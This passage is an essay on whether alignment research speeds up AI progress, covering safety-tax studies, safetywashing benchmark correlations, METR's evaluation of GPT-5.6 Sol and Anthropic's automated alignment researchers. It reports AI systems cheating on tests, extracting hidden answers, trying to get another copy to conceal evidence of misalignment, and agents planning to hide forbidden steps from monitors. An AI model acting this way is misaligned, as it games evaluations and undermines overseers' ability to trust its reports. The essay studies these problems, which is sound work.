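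The capability loss also varied between models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by about 7 points but a DeepSeek reasoning model's by only 1. Huang and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the training data already resembled the reasoning model's own writing. The reasoning model's safety also improved less. Its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

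Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the results. Ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset reduced the model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten examples reduced it only to 48.7%, a loss of 9 points instead of 39, and made the model nearly as safe, with 96.3% safe responses instead of 99.5%. Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss on a second dataset, but only about a fifth on a third.

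Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise most harmful requests. If that is true of larger models, much of the lost capability comes from clumsy training rather than from refusal itself. But even in the best result, the model lost 9 points. The scores may also measure more than reasoning. On one of the four tests, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, while an ordinary chat model of about the same size scored 57.4%. The researchers limited each answer, including the thinking, to 5,000 tokens, so some answers may have failed because they reached the limit.

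*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues reduced the capability losses from RLHF most by model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, though a small loss remained. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes choosing safety examples of moderate difficulty and using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to improve safety without reducing general ability.

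The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, while *SAVeR²* compares a model's reasoning accuracy before and after safety training and counts a tax only if accuracy falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also rejects the assumption that a loss is unavoidable, because studies of the tax have measured different things. Xie and colleagues' results vary widely between training methods, which is a good reason to agree.

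The effect of training on capability also varies among companies' own models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, which is everything a developer does after the initial training on text, including safety training. On a two-choice test of linguistic ability in 101 languages, Google's Gemma 4 lost 9.5 percentage points and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 lost 1.0. Gemma 4 lost twice as much as Gemma 3, while Qwen 3.5 lost less than half as much as Qwen 3. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, lost only 2.1 points, so the early pattern in which small models lost the most does not hold here. These figures can't isolate the effect of safety training, but they show that developers can make very different choices about which abilities to sacrifice.

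Capability lost to refusal training also need not slow AI research, because a company can sell the safe version of a model and let its own researchers use another. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "railfree", which presumably lacked some of the safeguards (METR, 2026). If a company's researchers use a version without the loss, the loss would mainly affect what the company can sell. Methods that reduce it would then speed up AI by making safe products more attractive and so bringing in money, as RLHF did.

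### One capability score and many safety tests

Developers often report that a new model scores higher than the last one on a safety benchmark. The improvement might come from safety work, or just from a larger training run. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which benchmarks can tell the difference. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
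2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)_i. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

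For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table lists some of their results.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used to study how people can supervise AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
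| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that a computer generates | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
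| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. The WMDP result is nearly automatic, because each correct answer about a dangerous subject counts against the model. Overall, scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability.

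MT-Bench, which tests what people prefer, is the benchmark most relevant to RLHF. People prefer correct and well-written answers, so it partly measures competence. Some models without chat training scored higher on it than many chat models. Training towards human ratings therefore rewards ability as well as obedience, and a laboratory can raise its "alignment" score by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such a capability gain as progress on safety.

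None of this shows that safety work makes models more capable. The correlations compare different models, which also differ in size, data and computing power. MT-Bench scores correlated at 79.8% with the amount of computing used in training, so a larger training run could raise both scores without any safety work. To find out what safety work does, researchers have to test the same model before and after it, as Bai, Huang and their colleagues did.

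Comparing different models can give a different result from comparing versions of the same model. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities, correlated at 95.5% with plain accuracy across language models, yet Ren and colleagues say it may be a good way to compare calibration methods on a single model. Resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly related to capability across their models, but training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal halved its reasoning accuracy.

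The correlations are more useful for predicting which safety problems will shrink as models grow. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave those problems alone and work on the ones that persist or get worse. Following this advice would also limit capability spillover, since a method that raises TruthfulQA scores may just be making the model more accurate. They also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. Their data don't support that claim, because tests of chat models from 2024 can't show whether a theory about much more capable systems is correct.

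### Later studies of the same benchmarks

Studies with other models support part of this analysis. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models in different orders. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found the same problem in part of BBQ, where the correlation with capability was 76.8%. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for a new model.

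*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from *Safetywashing* and finds that most of the safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability don't correlate with one another either, except for three jailbreak tests. Safety therefore isn't a single quantity that a developer can trade for capability, and training for one kind of safety may reduce a model's capability while training for another increases it.

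The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tests for AI agents that measured capability by combining two tests of knowledge. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Expanding the group to 40 models shrank the correlation to −0.16. Capability correlated positively with resistance to jailbreaks (+0.34), whereas Ren and colleagues had found weak negative correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety. More capable models do not seem to be reliably safer or more dangerous in these respects.

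Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can easily be misleading. Two of their safety tests seemed to conflict when they had run seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is enough to take a correlation of 80% seriously, but the −30% for jailbreaks could easily be due to chance.

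### Ability that people can rely on

Before-and-after tests and correlations both depend on the assumption that a high score means the model did the task. METR could not assume this in June 2026, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

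The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve publication of METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

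The figures still illustrate the difference between what a model can do and what people can rely on it to do. Someone who needs an honest solution to a task gets something like the 11.3-hour system. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that system roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic.

The model's raw ability may be higher, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. But the 270-hour figure doesn't measure this ability either, because finding a way into a hidden test takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to test. The 71-hour figure could also be too high if the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, because leaving those tasks out removes likely failures.

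If alignment training stopped the cheating without reducing ability, the 11.3-hour figure could only rise, because METR now counts cheating attempts as failures and some of the honest attempts that replaced them would succeed. Suppose the honest horizon were 71 hours. METR found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes almost a year, so better alignment would add about as much as a year of ordinary progress. If the honest horizon were 13 hours, the bottom of the interval, the gain would be less than a month of progress. We can't tell from the data which case is right, but a large gain from alignment is possible even if the same training slightly lowers the model's scores on other tests.

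Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to reduce cheating, but they may train the model to hide it instead. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had detected and reported the problems. It said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If hidden cheating replaced visible cheating, the measured horizon would rise towards 270 hours and the model would seem much more useful, even though the share of its work that people could use had not changed.

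## Using AI systems to do alignment research

If a model stops cheating on long tasks, people can rely on more of its research, including research on alignment. Several companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. A system trusted to run alignment experiments could also run capability experiments, so automating alignment research links alignment to acceleration more closely than RLHF or interpretability does. Supporters accept this risk because they doubt that human researchers can keep up once AI systems help build their successors.

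### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI expected RLHF to fail with such systems because people could no longer judge their work. It therefore wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. People would still have to align the first automated researcher themselves. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people judge difficult work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious computations inside the model.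 It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

In an earlier version of its plan, OpenAI conceded that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be dangerous if misaligned. In that case, the help would come too late.

OpenAI broke the team up after less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Anthropic has since run the most direct tests of the idea.

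### Weak-to-strong supervision

Those tests build on an experiment that the OpenAI team published in December 2023. Nobody can yet study people supervising a machine smarter than they are, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model supervise a large one:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
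2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched the small model's score, and a PGR of 1 means the errors in the small model's labels didn't lower the large model's score.

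The large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task in its initial training, so the labels only have to show it what people want. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also trained it to be confident in its own predictions. Recovery was poor when the task was predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is closer to RLHF. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition the share of the gap recovered (PGR) falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student widens, which is discouraging because the method is meant for very wide gaps.

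Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment might be easier than the real problem. A future model may be so good at predicting people that it learns to reproduce their mistakes. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman abilities.

Better weak-to-strong supervision also makes models more capable. PGR measures how accurate the large model becomes, so a method that raises it gets more usable ability out of a model trained on worse labels. Burns and colleagues listed this as an advantage because developers could use such a method long before anyone builds a superhuman model. A company that wanted AI to do research its staff could barely judge would need a similar method.

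### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that AI agents did far better than people on this problem. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the work for five days. Each had its own workspace, a vague hint about where to start, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that scored each attempt. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

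The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day put in 112 hours over seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues admit in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their technical account of the experiment, that this let the agents tune their methods to the test. But even agents without individual hints reached almost three times the human score, so the agents' advantage is probably real for this kind of problem.

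The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the large model choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

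Anthropic then tested whether the methods, which the agents had developed on a task of judging chat answers, also worked on mathematics and coding. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The methods have not yet carried over to production models. When the researchers used one to train Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods and give it a PGR of 0.78, so the trial seems not to have tested the method that scored the headline 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too little information out of the base model, and they tried only one idea. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such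 methods fail on large models. The headline result isn't evidence that they work there, because the large model in the main experiment had only 4 billion parameters.

### Ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a wider set of problems. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people measure success). In each attempt, the agents could train the model for about half an hour on one chip. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

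Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If a model's score on a benchmark rises from b to s, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed this share of the gap:

(s − b) / (1 − b)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that raises one score from 0.6 to 0.9 and another from 0.5 to 0.6 closes 75% of one gap and 20% of the other. The ordinary average is 47.5%, but the geometric mean is 39%, and it would be zero if either score had not improved. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

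According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is a much better trade-off than the refusal training that halved a model's reasoning scores, although three tests are too few to rule out damage to other abilities.

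The comparison with people covered seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas. They had up to eight hours each but could not test an idea and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%, so that proposal came much closer to the agents than the human average did.

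Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it benefits from luck, while the people had one attempt each. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so people may add little by suggesting where to start on problems like these.

Chen and colleagues also had a model align a stronger one, which is closer to OpenAI's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

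This result has several limitations. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the early Opus it was training, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI ability, and that Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also tuned its training data using Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult situations, and the final score came from the same audit. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. Still, a company that could do most of its alignment training in a few days would shorten each round of development.

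### Two open research questions

The agents did well when they had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no such score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

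Both rejected the agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the original authors' own. But they tested their hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of the $3,000, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. When AI reviewers pointed out problems with the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes.

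Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers also rejected the papers in every one of dozens of rounds, so human bias probably doesn't explain the result.

This doesn't contradict the experiments at Anthropic, where people had already chosen the failures, built the benchmarks and decided what counted as success. The agents only had to find a method that raised the score. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach, and they did both badly.

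Much capability research is also measured by a score. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that beat human experts at training a small language model quickly, and they note OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Someone could use Chen and colleagues' system for capability research by giving it different benchmarks. Agents with these strengths and weaknesses probably help capability research more than alignment research, because a larger share of capability research consists of raising a score that people already trust.

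### The argument for automation

Transformer reports that Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and wrote *Can we safely automate alignment research?* in 2025, thinks automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing a disaster. The main reason is a shortage of labour. By 2025, about 600 researchers were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, a small fraction of those working on AI as a whole. If AI systems take over capability research, alignment research will fall further behind if it still depends on human effort.

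Leike doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning smarter systems. He is also encouraged by recent models, which in his view are better aligned with each generation, though he concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" while models aren't superhuman.

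Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, make a more modest case. Alignment has more promising ideas than people to test them, and agents could take on the well-defined problems so that researchers have more time for the vaguer ones. They also suggest that agents may not need good judgement about which ideas are promising if they can cheaply try them all. The results support this only where a reliable score separates good ideas from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues had no such score, and dozens of rounds of revision didn't fix the papers.

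### Whether people could check the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, raise the main objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone.

A capability researcher can train a model and test whether it improved, but an alignment researcher can't safely test what a model would do if it could cause serious harm. Alignment researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People often make such judgments badly, and in alignment they may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

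Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Another danger is that many results may rest on the same mistake. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Agents run ten tests that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them pass any model, the chance of scheming is still about 9%. An eleventh test built on that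 assumption would hardly change that figure. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

The August experiment may provide an example. An Opus 4.8 monitor looked for cheating by the Opus 4.8 agents and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some had planned how to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But a monitor may miss the same things as the agents it watches, especially when both are the same model.

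Transformer also gives a reason to worry about honest mistakes. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work. The model had not mentioned these problems, but it identified them at once when users asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, blames reinforcement learning, which penalises a model for pointing out flaws in its own work.

Bowkis and colleagues make a strong case against relying on agents to certify a superhuman system. Their case against using agents to fix known failures is much weaker, because people can test those fixes repeatedly on models that are not yet very dangerous. They also don't measure how much worse agents' errors are than people's. An experiment could measure this by giving agents and people problems whose answers the experimenters already know.

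### Bottlenecks that both kinds of research share

Poor judgement and an inability to recognise dead ends would hold agents back in any kind of AI research. Fixing these faults so that agents could do alignment research would also remove an obstacle to automating capability research.

Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose accepting some of this risk. They want developers to concentrate on the skills that alignment research needs most, such as reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked, so that AI systems can take over safety work before they gain more dangerous abilities. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that this might accelerate AI development in general.

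One critic doubts that anyone can improve these skills separately. A technique that makes a model better at philosophy may also make it better at untidy research problems. Asking models to think step by step, for example, once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it helped lead to reasoning models. The critic also expects a lack of trust, rather than a lack of skill, to be the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI systems, and would prefer to work on trust directly.

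Bowkis and colleagues' contrast gives some support to Greenblatt and Stastny. If alignment research depends more on hard judgements than capability research does, better judgement should help it more. But capability research is a much larger field, so a smaller percentage gain there could still mean a large acceleration.

Making automated researchers trustworthy also has a downside, because it could speed up AI progress. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that alignment will be a major part of building these researchers, since research is hard to judge and AI systems have many ways to fool the judge. If nobody solves this problem, the essay argues, the first automated researchers will be caught deceiving people and dismissed as useless. Society would then have more time to prepare, which the essay considers a good outcome. In the growth model, the usable share of the researchers'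 output would stay low. But this argument depends on people catching the deception. A company that didn't notice it would keep using the deceptive agents, so there would be no delay and the agents would be no safer.

### Where the extra labour would go

Even an agent that was equally good at both kinds of research might not improve safety. An early critic of OpenAI's plan counted about 100 people at the company who worked mainly on capability and 30 who worked mainly on alignment. Suppose those 100 people would reach the next level of capability in a year, and that progress is proportional to labour:

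| Situation | Time to the next level | Alignment research done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 months | 30 researcher-years |
| AI triples the output of both groups | 4 months | 30 researcher-years |
| AI triples capability output but only doubles alignment output | 4 months | 20 researcher-years |
| AI triples both, and half the staff work on alignment | About 6 months | 100 researcher-years |

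When AI helps both groups equally, the company reaches the next level sooner but has done no more alignment research by then. It also has less time for anything that AI can't speed up, such as passing laws. When AI helps capability research more, as the 2026 experiments suggest it does, safety falls behind. To gain from automation, the company has to move people or computing power to alignment.

The critic expected companies to do the opposite, because a competitor might be only months behind and customers would want the better model. A company could even present capability work as safety work. If its current model doubled the speed of alignment research, its staff might argue that a slightly stronger model would make it ten times faster, and then make the same argument about the next model.

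### When to hand over the work

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the transfer of research to AI into work, review and decisions. It concludes that companies have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over the review. People still choose the broad direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. According to the paper, leading companies expect to finish the transfer in 2027 or 2028, when AI systems would develop their successors without human direction or approval.

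Human review is already rare. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged records and, by the report's estimate, at most about one in a million of all records.

Companies have a strong incentive to reduce human involvement further. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast. The gain for research as a whole would be smaller, because people can run several sessions at once.

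Pistillo and colleagues want governments to be able to see how much research has been handed over to AI systems. They propose that a US government centre for AI standards quickly set up a task force to write a common reporting standard, with particular attention to review and decisions. Reporting would not settle when a handover is safe, but governments need this information to enforce any limit on it.

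Bowkis and colleagues describe a gradual plan, based on earlier proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and others. Developers would first confirm that their agents were not scheming. The agents would then help gather evidence about each new generation, and would take over the main responsibility once they outperformed people at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues add that the agents must be reliable at tasks whose results people can't easily judge. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the agents of mid-2026 are far from meeting this condition.

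Greenblatt and Stastny see an advantage in handing work over to AI systems earlier, because a less capable model can do less damage if it is misaligned. This conflicts with waiting until agents surpass people at everything. A possible compromise is to hand over one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks whose results people can check and ending with decisions about release. Companies already follow roughly that order, though they appear to be doing so for speed.

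### How the gain could favour safety

OpenAI's promise of computing power, an attempt to favour safety, covered 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that fixed amount would be only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. A promise to devote a fixed percentage of current computing power, including the power that runs AI agents, would prevent this decline. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the company kept the promise.

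Reserved computing power would matter most for the harder problems. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour on one chip. They expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, and studying those would take many long, expensive runs. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

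Another approach is to give agents tasks that do little for capability. Of the ten failures in the August experiment, privacy violations, social bias and jailbreaks have little to do with how well a model does research. Fixing them would accelerate AI mainly by making products easier to sell. Fixing reward hacking, invented claims and concealed uncertainty would do more for capability, because they are among the main reasons people can't rely on research done by AI. They are also the failures developers most need to fix before trusting agents with alignment research. A better task is building tests that models can't distinguish from real use, which would make safety results more believable without making the models more useful.

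*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends building alignment benchmarks. If automated researchers will one day do a year's worth of today's alignment research in a day, methods invented now may matter little, but those researchers will still need a goal to work toward. This fits the 2026 experiments, in which the agents were good at raising scores but bad at deciding what to measure. But the benchmarks would have to be very robust, because an error in one would spread to all the research that relied on it. People would also have to keep replacing them as models improved.

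The essay also raises the possibility that only a more capable system can work out how to align a given model. In that case, better benchmarks would not help in time, because developers would have to build the more dangerous system first. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is mildly encouraging because a model made good progress on aligning a slightly stronger one, though it worked on failures that people already knew how to measure.

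## Anthropic, a company founded for safety, and its pace of development

Anthropic, which ran most of these experiments with automated alignment researchers, also sells some of the world's most capable models. Former OpenAI employees who feared powerful AI founded it in 2021 because they wanted a developer that put safety first. If the company has brought a singularity closer, it has probably done so mainly through competition, by adding one more developer that has to build powerful AI quickly to keep up.

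### Why a safety company builds leading models

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in models near human ability, so researchers with only weak models would never see them. Some alignment methods also work only with large models, as Christiano found with debate. And a company with a leading model has more influence over laws and industry practices.

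Anthropic admitted that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. But it also worried that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the best ones. It still makes this argument. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company, according to the contents list in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

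The experiments with automated researchers give this some support. A method that worked well on small models did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4, and only someone with a model like Sonnet 4 could have found that out. But Anthropic's agents also reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour using small open models that anyone can download. Safety researchers also need access to leading models more than they need to own them, and a developer can give outsiders access.

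### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it didn't want to speed up AI progress by showing what such a model could do. It began selling Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use.

If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, holding it back delayed that excitement by about five months. The delay to later progress was probably much shorter, since Christiano and his main critic both thought a year of extra investment would bring powerful AI forward by only weeks. A release might also have attracted little attention, as OpenAI's similar model for developers did.

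Anthropic's existence may also have offset some of the benefit. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI shortly before its leaders ordered staff to release one within weeks, which would explain OpenAI's fear of being upstaged. If the report is right, a model that Anthropic kept private for safety helped bring about the release that started the race. The rumours were probably not the only reason for that release, because OpenAI also had to worry about Google.

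### Growth and the pledge to pause

Anthropic grew quickly once it started selling Claude. By the end of 2025 it had about 3,000 employees and a valuation of $183 billion, as Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10-fold a year, versus 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI. In November 2026 the company was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

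Anthropic's main answer to the worry that this growth would push safety aside was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training, whatever its competitors were doing, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on regular risk reports and published plans for safety work.

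The argument for the change is reasonable. If one company stops while equally capable and less careful ones continue, the danger arrives at nearly the same time, and the careful company has less influence over it. But a leader is least likely to have a significant lead when the race is close, so under the new condition Anthropic no longer promises to pause in the situation where people would most want it to. Anthropic also helped create that situation by becoming one of the leaders. It can still choose to pause, and it halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

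### The charge and the reply

Critics say that Anthropic added a competitor to a race its founders considered dangerous. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company had told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Such a pitch to investors gives rivals a reason to hurry, whatever the company's motives.

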